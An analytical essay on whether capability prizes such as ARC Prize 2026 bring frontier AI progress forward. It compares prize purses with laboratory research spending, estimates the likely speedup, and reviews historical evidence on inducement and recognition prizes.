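# Whether Prizes for AI Capabilities Speed Up Frontier AI Progress

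## What is a capability prize, and what would it mean for one to speed up frontier AI?

ARC Prize 2026 is a contest that offers $2 million to people who build AI systems that can solve unfamiliar puzzles and games. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, lists three goals: to get more researchers exploring new ideas, to make open-source progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), and to "Accelerate the discovery of AGI". By AGI the foundation means a system that can pick up any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person does. The contest is a capability prize, a reward that a sponsor announces in advance for making an AI system perform better at some task. People disagree about whether such prizes make advances happen sooner. A few million dollars is little compared with what the leading AI companies spend, and those companies have their own reasons to move quickly.

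François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the puzzles in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which he later renamed ARC-AGI. A solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies that rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memory should not help. The 2026 contest uses a harder set from 2025, ARC-AGI-2. People need about five minutes for each of its puzzles, compared with half a minute for the originals. The contest also uses small turn-based games, which the foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Players get no instructions and must work out by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning. Their score depends on how few moves they make compared with people playing the game for the first time.

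A sponsor may not pay out all the prize money it advertises. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* assigns $850,000 to the games. Of that, $700,000 goes to the first entrant whose system scores 100%, or carries over to the next contest if nobody does. ARC Prize will pay the remaining $150,000 regardless, half for the top scores and half for teams that publish their code by two dates during the year. Entrants in every part of the contest must release their methods for anyone to use, and their systems run without internet access. Submissions close on 2 November 2026, and the foundation plans to announce results on 4 December.

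### Inducement and recognition

Economists and policy researchers distinguish two kinds of prize. An inducement prize sets a goal in advance to draw effort towards it, while a recognition prize, such as a Nobel Prize, rewards work already done. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that reviewed the evidence on prizes for the funder Open Philanthropy, makes the same distinction and notes that relatively little has been published on large inducement prizes.

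A capability prize is an inducement prize for better AI performance. Sponsors outside AI also pay for better performance on a known task. *A Taxonomy of Technology Prizes and Contests* includes a contest in which electric utilities offered cash to the refrigerator maker that could best cut energy costs. The utilities held back part of the money and paid it out for each new refrigerator the winner sold, so the prize rewarded use as well as invention.

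Real contests can combine prizes for future work with awards for existing work. ARC Prize also gives awards for papers, and Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that they added five runner-up awards, which paid for work that already existed, because the submissions were so good.

Most capability prizes need a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, such as ARC-AGI-2, that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. The relevant comparison in this dispute is with a frontier laboratory, a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

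### The difference between two dates

To say that a prize sped something up is to compare two dates. Counterfactual acceleration is how much earlier an advance arrives with the prize than it would have arrived without it:

counterfactual acceleration = (date without the prize) − (date with the prize)

Suppose a contest opens in January and a team publishes a new training method in June. If another group would otherwise have found the method in August, the prize brought it forward by two months. If the winners were already working on it and would have published in June anyway, the prize did not speed it up, though the sponsor still pays. A contest can even delay an advance by pulling a team away from work that would have produced it sooner. Nobody can observe when the advance would have come without the prize, so every estimate of counterfactual acceleration includes a guess about what people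 would otherwise have done.

A payout is weak evidence about that missing date, partly because it depends on how the sponsor wrote the rules. For 2026, the foundation guarantees that the ARC-AGI-2 grand prize will go to the best team, so somebody will win it however little the contest achieves. No team claimed the grand prize for an 85% score in 2024 or 2025, but either contest could still have led to some useful idea sooner.

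A record score on a prize's benchmark doesn't show that the prize caused the progress. When the foundation released the ARC-AGI-3 games in March 2026, the best model from a frontier laboratory scored 0.5%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7%, and 99.9% with a second harness (the software around a model that controls, among other things, what it carries over from one step to the next). The jump came in a contest year, but the foundation measured it in its own test runs. Astra could not have entered the contest, because the ban on internet access excludes every model that a company serves from its own computers. OpenAI may have cared about these games because the contest had made them famous, or Astra may have improved at them as it improved at most things, and the score alone can't show which.

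Another possible measure is the number of entrants. The 2025 contest drew 1,455 teams, who submitted 15,154 entries. This number is closer to what the sponsor is paying for, but it combines added effort, which nobody would have made without the prize, with redirected effort, which contestants moved from another topic. A student who gives up her weekends to compete adds effort, while a start-up that changes its plans mostly redirects it. The Decoder reported the organisers' claim that at least seven well-funded AI start-ups had changed their plans for ARC.

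The number of teams that enter is also only loosely related to the size of the prize. The first ARC contest, in 2020, offered $20,000 and drew 913 teams. The 2024 contest offered over $1 million, about fifty times as much, and drew 1,430 teams, 57% more. The larger prize may have led each team to do more work, which the number of teams doesn't measure, and the contests differed in other ways. Still, it seems that many people would enter for a very small prize.

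### What might arrive sooner, and where

Saying that a prize made an advance arrive earlier is ambiguous unless we specify where it arrived. The strong claim is that a prize might bring the frontier forward, so that the world's strongest systems can do something in spring that they would otherwise have first done in autumn. This possibility worries people who think AI is already moving too fast.

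A prize might instead help open or academic systems catch up sooner with the laboratories. The winning entry in the 2025 contest solved 24% of the ARC-AGI-2 test puzzles at $0.20 each, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with a harness by the company Poetiq, reached 54% on the same benchmark at $31 each. The organisers still continued the contest for another year because they want a fully open solution that others can reproduce. If a team delivers one, universities and small firms will gain something the laboratories already had, without advancing the frontier.

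A prize could also change the direction of research without changing when any capability arrives. According to The Decoder's *$1 million ARC Prize aims to refocus researchers on general AI research*, Chollet wanted at the launch to steer the field back towards general intelligence. Some entrants do try approaches that the laboratories do not. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), by Case and Danger, describes a puzzle solver that doesn't use neural networks, the technique behind nearly all current AI. The solver searches for short programs that reproduce the example grids. Case and Danger report that it solves 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each, and 31.5% on the contest's leaderboard when combined with the 2025 winner. They present it as a proof of concept and do not want the field to abandon neural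 networks. It is unclear how much work like this will matter to the laboratories, if it matters at all.

These outcomes can overlap, since a laboratory can read whatever an academic team publishes. But a sponsor can achieve its goals through faster catch-up or a change of direction without speeding up the frontier. At launch, ARC Prize (2024) said its goals were to increase the number of people in frontier AGI research, to popularise a measure of progress, and to solve the benchmark and learn something from it. It did not list acceleration, although Mike Knoop, the other co-founder, was already talking about it in interviews.

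### Four channels

A contest can advance the frontier only if it passes something to a frontier laboratory or changes what the laboratory does. This could happen through effort, methods, people or attention.

Effort is the work contestants put into the problem. For example, within days of the 2024 launch, Ryan Greenblatt built a search procedure around OpenAI's GPT-4o that cost about $10,000 to run.

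Methods are techniques that a laboratory adopts from published entries. The foundation expects the best general ideas from outside harnesses to end up inside commercial models, and says this happened with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. By its account, DeepMind first tried the technique as a wrapper around OpenAI's GPT-3, and OpenAI later built the idea into its o1 model. But DeepMind was itself a large laboratory and the account involves no contest, so the example is better evidence that ideas spread between laboratories than that they spread from prizes.

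A prize can affect AI progress through people, because a contest shows employers whom to recruit. Knoop had seen a handful of people online promise a million-dollar job offer to anyone who solved ARC.

Attention is a prize's effect on what laboratories measure and improve. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI reported ARC scores in their public model documentation in 2025, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) is entirely about the company's own results on the games. A prize can have this effect even if nobody wins it and, in principle, even if it offers hardly any money.

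### Scarce ideas, or laboratories that would get there anyway

Knoop, a co-founder of the workflow automation company Zapier, started and sponsored the prize because he thought AI had run short of ideas. He explained why in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview two weeks after the launch, *Zapier’s Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI*. When he went back to ARC, he expected scores to be approaching human level, as they were on other benchmarks, but found that progress was slowing. He attributed this to the commercial success of large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Money and talent had gone into making these models bigger. The leading companies had also stopped explaining how their systems worked, even though language models had come out of six or seven years of open research in which groups built on one another's work.

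He thinks prizes can be extremely effective, but only in a narrow set of cases, where progress is "idea rate limited", one person or a small team could have the idea, and others can quickly check it and build on it. He thought ARC was one of these cases. Most of the people who had tried it were outsiders, with backgrounds in fields like physics or video game programming, and he expected the breakthrough to come from someone like them. A large prize could also make the benchmark better known. When he asked researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area, about nine in ten knew Chollet's name, but only one or two in ten had heard of his benchmark.

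Knoop said the danger was that the missing ideas would not come at all. According to the launch announcement, the world's chance of discovering AGI was falling and would likely keep falling if research stayed closed. This is a bold claim, since it implies that AGI might arrive very late without the prize.

Sceptics think the laboratories would make the same advances without prizes, because they have the staff, the computers and a large financial incentive. Knoop conceded part of this in the same interview, when he said that most of the laboratories were working on new ideas internally, whatever they said about scale. Contestants did make progress on the original ARC puzzles in 2024, reaching 53.5% by training their models further on each new puzzle. But the foundation credits OpenAI's o1 and o3 with what it calls the key innovation, reasoning at length before answering. About six months before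 o3's result, ARC Prize had declared in its launch announcement that progress had stalled. By the time of the result, it was writing that progress was "no longer stalled", though it still wanted new ideas. In 2026 the foundation described the main achievement of its first two benchmarks as "signaling and quantifying" the arrival of these models, which credits the benchmarks with measuring the advance rather than causing it.

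The organisers can still reply that one laboratory finding one idea does not mean that the laboratories will find the next one promptly. If the laboratories all make similar bets, a contest that pays outsiders to try something else might reach an idea years before they do. If they are already trying most things in private, the outsiders might be only a few weeks ahead. The two sides disagree about the length of that lead, which may vary from problem to problem. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues now say that on the grid puzzles the remaining obstacle to high accuracy is mainly engineering, while solving the puzzles cheaply still requires new science. A rich company can pay for engineering, so by the organisers' own account a prize could speed up progress most where the problem is efficiency.

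## How does prize money compare with what the laboratories already spend?

Of ARC Prize's $2 million for 2026, $850,000 is for the games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* lists another $700,000 for the grid puzzles, made up of $275,000 in progress prizes, a $275,000 grand prize and a $150,000 bonus. The remaining $450,000 is for the paper awards. If no entrant scores 100% on the games, the foundation will pay out at most $1.3 million this year.

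The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize has a larger fund than ARC Prize. The trading firm XTX Markets set it up in 2023 with $10 million and reserved half for the first openly shared model to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. The other half pays for a series of smaller contests, so the amount offered each year is closer to ARC Prize's.

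### What OpenAI and Anthropic spend on research

OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, up from $7.81 billion in 2024, according to TechSpot. At the 2025 rate, the company spent the equivalent of the whole ARC purse about every 55 minutes. Research made up about 56% of its total costs that year. The spending figures come from press reports, not published accounts. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026) traces them to the Financial Times, which cited numbers shared by an independent journalist and confirmed by unnamed people familiar with the matter.

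OpenAI is clearly spending more in 2026 than in 2025, when its costs were $34 billion for the whole year. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, which together imply costs of about $21 billion in three months. How much of that went to research is a guess, but if research kept its 56% share, OpenAI was spending on it at a rate of about $47 billion a year.

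Anthropic's numbers are firmer, because the company published a prospectus for its initial public offering. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reported that the company recorded $7.3 billion of compute and infrastructure spending for 2025 and almost $9 billion for the first half of 2026. Both totals include the cost of running Claude, Anthropic's model, for paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) tried to separate out the research. From the $8.95 billion reported for the half-year, it subtracted the $2.38 billion that Anthropic reported for serving customers and its own estimate of at most $640 million for free users. The remaining $5.93 billion covers training, research and the company's internal use of Claude, which includes some ordinary office work. It leaves out researchers' salaries.

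Anthropic's 2025 costs provide a rough check on this kind of estimate. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, used press reports from late that year to estimate the company's training costs at $4.1 billion and its serving costs at $2.7 billion. Their sum, $6.8 billion, is fairly close to the $7.3 billion total that the prospectus later gave.

Anthropic has also signed deals for future computing capacity, which Tom's Hardware adds up to roughly $800 billion, with terms running into 2036. The calculation below doesn't compare $2 million with that total, because most of the money is for capacity that Anthropic has yet to receive, and because the company runs all its computing as one shared pool, so outsiders can't tell how much will go to research and how much to customers. The calculation also leaves out Google DeepMind, because its parent company, Alphabet, reports research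 spending for the whole group, which includes work on search, phones and self-driving cars.

### How much work does a prize dollar attract?

Sponsors have a good reply, that contestants spend more than the purse. Leverage is contestants' total spending divided by the purse. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for the first private crewed spacecraft to reach space twice within two weeks, and by one estimate teams spent at least $100 million trying to win it, a leverage of at least 10. The Northrop Grumman Lunar Lander Challenge had a leverage of 10, with $20 million of spending for a $2 million purse.

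The lowest leverage figures in Rethink Priorities' review were around 2 or 3. The highest was 50, for the DARPA Grand Challenge, a driverless-vehicle race run by the US military's research agency. Rethink Priorities' own best guess, with 80% confidence, was that large inducement prizes (at least $100,000) have an average leverage of 2 to 10. The reviewers hadn't vetted any of the examples, and they suspected that researchers were less likely to study prizes that failed.

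Another reason to be careful with the top of the range is that the person who estimated 50 for the DARPA race also estimated 40 for the Ansari X Prize, four times the other estimate for that prize. Estimates depend heavily on what one counts, such as money from a team's own sponsors or its members' unpaid weekend work. Any leverage figure also includes money that contestants would have spent on similar work without the prize.

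ARC contests probably have lower leverage than the space prizes, because a team that wants to reach space has to buy a rocket, while an ARC team has to fit its system inside a small computing budget. Chollet and colleagues reported that the 2025 winner cost $0.20 per puzzle to run. Even if all 15,154 entries that year had cost as much, the total would have been about $300,000 for each hundred puzzles. The limits apply when the organisers score an entry, so a team can spend what it likes on training a model beforehand. But the model has to be small enough to run within the limits, which restricts how much the extra money can help.

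That means most of what contestants put in must be their own time. For a $2 million purse to have a leverage of 10, the 1,455 teams that entered in 2025 would have to contribute an average of about $13,700 each. If an hour of a contestant's time is worth $100, that's 137 hours per team, or more than three weeks of full-time work. The strongest teams surely did more, but the average team submitted only about ten entries, and adapting a public solution may take no more than a few evenings.

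If 100 serious teams each worked 500 hours and the other 1,355 teams each worked 20, the total would be 77,100 hours, worth $7.7 million, and the leverage would be about 4. The hours per team are invented, but a leverage of 10 would require fairly generous assumptions.

Leverage also tends to be highest when the purse is small. If each of the 913 teams in the $20,000 contest of 2020 worked 20 hours, the leverage was about 90. The same multiple would not hold for a $2 million purse, because most of the additional money goes to people who would have taken part anyway.

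A separate 2022 Rethink Priorities study of a very large prize for AI safety research shows how low leverage could be. It started from a guess that the Millennium Prizes, which reward solutions to seven famous mathematical problems, had drawn 7 million hours of work over about twenty years. The researcher supposed that a decently run safety prize might attract a fortieth of that, or 175,000 hours. A $100 million purse would then come to about $570 per hour of work. If an hour of work is valued at $100, the leverage would be less than 0.2, so the sponsor would be offering more than five dollars for every dollar of effort. The researcher spent about 16 hours on the whole study and called it very preliminary, so it shows only that a leverage above 1 isn't guaranteed.

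The calculation below uses 10, a deliberately generous figure for a purse the size of ARC Prize's.

### The effort calculation

Suppose the field's annual progress is proportional to R^λ, where R is research spending in dollars and λ (lambda) measures how strongly progress responds to spending. Doubling spending doubles the pace of progress if λ = 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ = 0.5. The value of λ might be below 1 because researchers repeat each other's work or have to wait for the same computers.

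Now let a prize add a small fraction x to the input. The pace changes by a factor of

(1 + x)^λ ≈ 1 + λx

so in one year the field makes 1 + λx years' worth of progress. It ends the year ahead by λx years, which is

gain in days ≈ 365 · λ · x

With a $2 million purse and a leverage of 10, contestants add $20 million. If yearly research input is $20 billion, x is 0.1%. The gain is then 0.37 days (about 9 hours) if λ = 1, and half that if λ = 0.5.

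The $20 billion is a round number, close to what OpenAI alone spent in 2025. The table repeats the calculation with the spending figures above, keeping the purse at $2 million and the leverage at 10.

| Yearly research input | What it covers | x | Gain if λ = 1 | Gain if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $19.2 billion | OpenAI in 2025 | 0.104% | 9.1 hours | 4.6 hours |
| $31 billion | OpenAI in 2025, plus Anthropic's first half of 2026 doubled | 0.064% | 5.6 hours | 2.8 hours |
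| $59 billion | OpenAI at its guessed rate for late 2026, plus the same Anthropic figure | 0.034% | 3.0 hours | 1.5 hours |

The $31 billion row has better evidence behind it, though it mixes two years. The $59 billion row is probably more accurate for 2026, but it depends on the guess that OpenAI's research share hasn't changed. Anthropic's figure may also now be too low. Its compute and infrastructure spending reached $9.86 billion in the third quarter, more than in the previous six months combined, according to Sacra, an investor-research firm. But $5 billion of that went to expensive short-term capacity, which Anthropic buys when customer demand exceeds its supply, so it would be risky to assume that two-thirds of the total went to research.

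Every row overstates the gain, because none includes Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or the Chinese laboratories. The gain also shrinks as the laboratories grow. The same $20 million of effort would have been worth about 22 hours when measured against OpenAI's 2024 research budget.

The speedup stays small at other values of leverage. With $31 billion of input and λ = 1, a leverage of 2 brings the frontier forward by about one hour, and a leverage of 50 by about 28 hours. To bring it forward by a month at a leverage of 10, a sponsor would need a purse of about $255 million, and leverage would probably fall long before the purse got that large.

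### Is a contest dollar worth as much as a laboratory dollar?

The calculation assumes that it is. This is the weakest step, and it could be wrong in either direction.

A contest dollar may be worth less than a laboratory dollar, for several reasons. All the teams work on the same puzzles at the same time, so many of their entries must be near copies of one another. The computing cap pushes contestants towards small models, and some tricks that make a small model better at grid puzzles may do nothing for a very large one. Many contestants work in their spare time, without the internal tools and unpublished results available to laboratory staff. But laboratories waste effort too. They keep their methods secret, so OpenAI and Anthropic presumably pay to discover many of the same things separately. A contest with open code avoids some of this duplication.

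The main reason to think a contest dollar is worth more is that contestants may work on ideas the laboratories neglect. The formula treats all AI research as a single pool of money, but some topics receive very little. If the whole world spends $50 million a year on a topic and contestants add $20 million, the input rises by 40%. With λ = 1, the topic gains an extra 146 days of progress in a year, and with λ = 0.5 it still gains more than two months. Knoop had this situation in mind when he said that AI was short of ideas. But progress in one small topic only moves the frontier if the laboratories turn out to need that topic, and most neglected topics are presumably neglected because they look unpromising.

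Multiplying the result by q, the value of a contest dollar relative to a laboratory dollar, allows for both possibilities. In the $31 billion case with λ = 1, a q of 0.1 cuts the gain to about half an hour, and a q of 10 raises it to just over two days. A gain of one month needs a q of about 127. It seems very unlikely that ordinary contest work is on average 127 times as productive as work inside OpenAI. A contest could reach that level only if a few entries contained something very valuable, and then the amount of effort would matter much less than the value of a single new method.

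So the effort that prizes add seems too small to matter by itself. If ARC Prize speeds up the frontier by weeks, it must do so through its effect on methods, people or attention.

### What the laboratories pay for the same things

Laboratories already buy what a capability prize tries to attract, namely hard tasks and talented people, and they pay far more than any sponsor.

Training tasks are automatically scored exercises, often inside a simulated program or website, on which a model practises until it improves. ARC's games resemble them, although the foundation built the games to test models. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year. Anthropic may not have spent that much, but $1 billion is 500 times ARC Prize's purse, and it would cover only one company's spending on one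 part of training.

The gap is just as wide in spending on staff. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. He had an interest in making a rival look desperate, so the number is open to some doubt. Company-wide figures are more reliable. OpenAI's stock-based pay came to over $2.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. That is about $2 million every two hours, though it covers salespeople and managers as well as researchers.

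These prices make it unlikely that many top researchers would leave a laboratory to compete for a $275,000 grand prize. A contest is more likely to attract people the laboratories haven't hired, and it gets less of their time than a job would. The Rethink Priorities study of safety prizes used this to argue for salaries, which buy nearly full-time work, while a prize may buy ten hours of optional work.

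But a high market price can also make a prize more useful to the laboratories than you would expect from its purse. Because ARC Prize's winners must publish their code, a company can get a winning method for free and then spend its own money developing it. The calculation above leaves this out because it counts only the contestants' work.

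## What do studies of prizes outside AI show?

The effort calculation counted all of the contestants' work as added effort, but some of it is surely redirected from other projects. A sponsor can't tell how much by counting entrants. Measuring it requires a comparison group, such as inventors of similar machines that had no prize that year, and few studies have one.

Rethink Priorities found only one study that establishes an effect of inducement prizes on the number of patents. The reviewers also found two articles on intermediate outcomes, including work by Sigurdson, in which prizes led to more, and more varied, collaboration between co-authors and influenced the direction of research. Other research on prizes is about how to structure them. Graff Zivin and Lyons, in *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, compare paying a single winner with rewarding more contributors.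 That comparison would help a sponsor who has already decided to run a contest, but it doesn't show what the contestants would have done without one.

### A century of farm machinery

*Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011), the study that Rethink Priorities singled out, is about English farm machinery. From 1839 the Royal Agricultural Society of England held an annual show, where it gave cash and medals for the best inventions, such as ploughs, reapers and steam engines. It published the list of prizes a year before each show, so these were inducement prizes, although the judges could also reward inventions that were not on the list. The study compares the records of 98 shows up to 1939, covering 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards, with British patents for the same kinds of machine.

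The judges were strict. They tested reapers on working farms during the harvest, and the society's engineer invented an instrument to measure how hard a horse had to pull each plough. In 1877 the society offered a gold medal for a machine that could bind cut corn into sheaves, but the judges withheld it because no entry worked well enough. The society offered the medal again in 1878, and an improved machine by the American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick won it. The society had first offered the medal only after its representative saw McCormick's machines binding corn at an exhibition in Philadelphia in 1876, so the medal can at most have sped up development that was already under way.

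Any simple comparison of years with and without prizes has the same problem. The society might have offered prizes for harvesters because people were already improving them, in which case the number of patents would have risen anyway.

A fixed schedule removes most of this problem. By the mid-1850s the society had more entries than it could test, so in 1855 it divided the machines into three groups, one for tilling and draining the soil, one for growing and harvesting crops, and one for preparing crops for market and food for cattle. It tested each group every third year from 1856 to 1872, regardless of how much progress inventors were making on those machines at the time. If patents for a kind of machine rise when its group is tested, compared with its own trend and with other machines in the same year, the prizes are the likely cause.

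Brunt and colleagues estimate an equation of this form for each category of machine in each year:

expected patents = exp(a · log(cash) + b · medals + category + year + category trend)

The last three terms account for some categories always producing more patents, some years producing more, and categories growing at different speeds. The coefficients a and b show how patents vary with cash and medals. For gold medals in the rotation years, b is 0.148, so one more gold medal goes with 16% more patents (e^0.148 ≈ 1.16). For cash, a is 0.011, so doubling the cash goes with 0.8% more patents (2^0.011 ≈ 1.008).

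The table gives the main estimates, with "unclear" marking those that are not statistically distinguishable from zero. Renewed patents are those whose owners paid a £50 fee to keep them in force after the third year, so they were probably worth more than the rest. The last column shows how the gold-medal estimate changes when the equation also includes cash, which matters because the society tended to offer both for the same machines.

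| Outcome | Years | Cash doubled | One more gold medal | Gold medal, allowing for cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrants | 1839–1939 | +7% | +53% | unclear |
| Entrants | 1856–1872 | +12% | +144% | unclear |
| Patents | 1839–1939 | unclear | unclear | unclear |
| Patents | 1856–1872 | +0.8% | +16% | +12% |
| Renewed patents | 1853–1880 | unclear | unclear | unclear |
| Renewed patents | 1856–1872 | unclear | +23% | unclear |

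The prizes attracted entrants, but the estimated effect of gold medals on entry depends on which other variables the equation includes. The evidence that the prizes produced more inventions is weaker because it comes entirely from the rotation years.

It is surprising that the effect appears in the years when a fixed rotation set the prize categories. If the society had favoured fashionable machines in the other years, the estimates for those years should be too high, yet they are close to zero. Brunt and colleagues suggest that the rotation gave inventors more time to prepare. They also note that an inventor who knows ploughs are next year's category may hold back a new plough until then. Patents would then bunch in the prize years although nobody had invented anything sooner, and farmers would get some ploughs later than they would have without the prize. The fixed schedule therefore prevents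 bias from the society's choice of machines, but makes it harder to tell whether prizes sped up invention or only changed when inventors patented.

There are errors in the other direction too. More than four-fifths of the entries have no matching patent, and the estimates exclude any patent that an inventor filed before or after the year of the show.

The numbers behind the gold-medal result are also small. The society announced only 16 gold medals in the whole period, some of them outside the rotation years. Harvesting machinery averaged 28 patents a year over the century, so a 16% increase would be four or five extra patents a year.

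### Why medals did more than cash

A typical cash prize was about a third of the price of one winning machine. The makers told the society in 1848 that even when they won, the money didn't cover their expenses and lost time. A medal was worth more because it helped them sell. Farmers had no easy way to compare ploughs, and a manufacturer with a medal could advertise that independent judges had compared them and preferred his.

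The number of cash prizes also mattered more than their size in attracting entrants. Doubling the number drew 23% more entrants, while raising the average value drew slightly fewer. This fits the ARC contests, where a much larger prize pool drew only modestly more teams.

### Did inventors just change topic?

Established manufacturers believed that the prizes made people work harder. In 1855 a group of them objected to the "undue stimulus to competition", and in 1856 another complained that somebody would always be looking for an improvement.

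Brunt and colleagues checked whether prizes redirected effort by following people who entered more than once. Of the 705 people who entered in the rotation years, 454 came back at least once, and 95 of those had moved to another category. But people were not detectably more likely to move into a category when it offered prizes. The same was true of inventors who took out farming patents and never entered a competition. Among these non-entrants alone, one more gold medal was associated with 36% more renewed patents, after controlling for cash. The prize list seems to have influenced people who did not compete, perhaps because they learned from it which machines farmers needed.

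This is decent evidence against large-scale switching, but the estimates are imprecise, so a moderate amount of switching could have gone unnoticed. The test also follows people only between kinds of farm machinery. An engineer who gave up work on textile machines to build a steam plough would look like a new entrant, even though he had switched fields.

The claim about redirected effort also exists in two versions. In the abstract of their working paper, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas write that redirection cannot explain the boost to innovation, and the journal's abstract for *Inducement prizes and innovation* (2012) keeps that sentence. But at least one online bibliography lists the journal article with an abstract in which they write that redirection explains part of the boost. The second version is easier to defend, given how little the test can detect.

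Their other main claim became more modest. A discussion paper also called *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* reported large effects on the quality of inventions, while the journal abstract mentions only an impact on patents.

### Inventors who skipped the prizes

The Royal Society of Arts in London, an older society, had a much worse experience with prizes, largely because of its rule against patents. From 1754 it published lists of inventions it wanted and offered cash or medals for them. It would not reward a patented invention, and winners had to give up any claim to a patent. Khan (2017), in *Prestige and Profit*, matched a random sample of about 2,500 of its awards up to 1850 with patent records.

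Only 14.8% of the awards were for things an inventor could have patented. Up to 1782, the society gave 55% of the money it paid out to painting, drawing and the other "polite arts", and 16% to manufacturing and mechanics together. The industrial revolution was starting then, but most of its famous inventors never won an award.

Khan's explanation is adverse selection, where the terms of an offer attract the people with the least to contribute. Inventors with valuable inventions patented them and ignored the prize. John Morris, a carpenter from Greenwich, turned down the society's twenty guineas for his improved window shutters because he preferred a patent. Even the society's own officers chose patents. Bryan Donkin, a vice president, won gold medals for a tachometer and a counting machine but patented his major inventions in printing and textiles.

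Khan also finds that fields in which the society gave medals went on to produce fewer patents through 1890. This is harder to interpret because, as she acknowledges, it could have causes other than adverse selection. Many members were landowners who cared about trees and paintings, so they would have directed prizes away from industry even if every inventor in Britain had wanted to compete. The society also chose targets poorly. In 1795 it was still offering premiums for spinning wheels, decades after manufacturers had mechanised spinning.

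Her study is strong evidence about who enters a prize contest, but much weaker evidence about how much harder prizes made people work, because it has no comparison group of similar inventors who had no prize to compete for.

The rule on patents probably explains much of the difference between the two societies. The agricultural society let inventors enter machines they had already patented, so a medal advertised something they could still sell. The Society of Arts made inventors choose between a patent and a prize.

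The society offered a premium for an improvement in ironmaking without success, and better rules wouldn't have helped. Robert Dossie, one of the society's keenest supporters, explained in 1768 that only the owners of large ironworks could make the improvement, and that they already had "infinitely greater inducements than the sum offered" to do so.

### What happens to a scientific topic after a prize

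Much more data exists on recognition prizes. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, collected data on 405 scientific prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each winner to any topic with at least ten of the winner's papers, which gave them 11,539 prizewinning topics in 19 disciplines. They matched each of these with five other topics in the same discipline that had grown at the same rate in each of the ten years before the prize, using six measures that included papers, citations and the number of new scientists.

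The prizewinning topics pulled ahead of the matched topics within a year. Ten years after the prize, they were producing 40% more papers and gaining 37% more new entrants and 47% more star scientists, whom Jin and colleagues define as the most-cited 5% of a discipline.

Funding doesn't seem to be the reason. The researchers looked at 2,853 prizewinning topics that had grants from the US National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Before the prize, these topics had no more funding than similar topics, and their funding stayed about the same afterwards. The test leaves out other funders, so it can't rule out that funding rose after prizes in fields such as physics or computer science.

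Jin and colleagues describe the relationship between prizes and growth as non-causal, with good reason. Matching removes topics that were already visibly taking off, but a prize committee knows things that don't appear in publication counts. Suppose a group publishes a technique that makes a difficult topic much easier. The committee honours the group the following year, and hundreds of scientists take up the technique, as they would have done without the prize. The data would look the same if the prize had caused the growth. Growth was also faster when the prize honoured recent work, as you would expect if committees were good at spotting rising topics, although a prize may instead have more influence on a young topic. And 40% of the prizewinning topics did not outgrow their matched topics.

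Even if the prizes caused the growth, some of it must be redirected effort. About 46% of the new entrants were at the start of their careers. The rest had published before, so they had presumably moved from other topics, and the study doesn't measure how much research on those topics was lost.

Redirection can also inflate the comparison, because the matched topics come from the same discipline. Suppose two topics have 100 scientists each and a prize draws ten people from one to the other. The prizewinning topic now has 110 scientists to the other's 90, which makes it 22% larger, although it grew by only 10% and the discipline didn't grow at all. A prize may also draw attention away from related work. Jin and colleagues cite earlier research in which papers by matched contenders, scientists with similar records who did not win, received fewer citations than expected after somebody else won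 the prize.

Money mattered little here too. Prizes with money attached predicted 1.9% more growth in citations than prizes without, while a one-standard-deviation increase in the recency of the honoured work predicted 14.6% more. Myers also found, in a 2020 study cited by Jin and colleagues, that funding only weakly induces scientists to change the direction of their research. Contest prize money is less certain than a grant, since most entrants get nothing, so cash alone probably wouldn't persuade many established scientists to switch.

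### Why people enter

For *Grand Innovation Prizes*, Murray, Stern and colleagues (2012) observed the Progressive Automotive X Prize while it was running and interviewed and surveyed the people involved. The prize offered $10 million for clean cars that could travel more than 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol and that a manufacturer could produce commercially.

The contest began with 111 teams and 136 vehicles, according to MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012). The teams included start-ups, racing enthusiasts, families, university groups and high-school students. Most of the money came from team members and their friends and relatives, and three teams each spent more than they could have won. In the surveys, entrants mentioned publicity, the chance to develop new markets and having fun, and winning was not an important motive for many of them.

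Some of this looks like added effort. A family that built a car in its garage probably wouldn't have spent the money on other research. A start-up that already had a car in development may have entered mainly for the publicity, in which case the contest added little. The study has no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the total was added effort. A sponsor also can't assume that a purse will attract entrants to a badly run contest. The organisers staged a series of public races to keep people interested, and they had to split the competition into two divisions along the way. Murray concluded that running a prize well costs a good deal on top of the purse.

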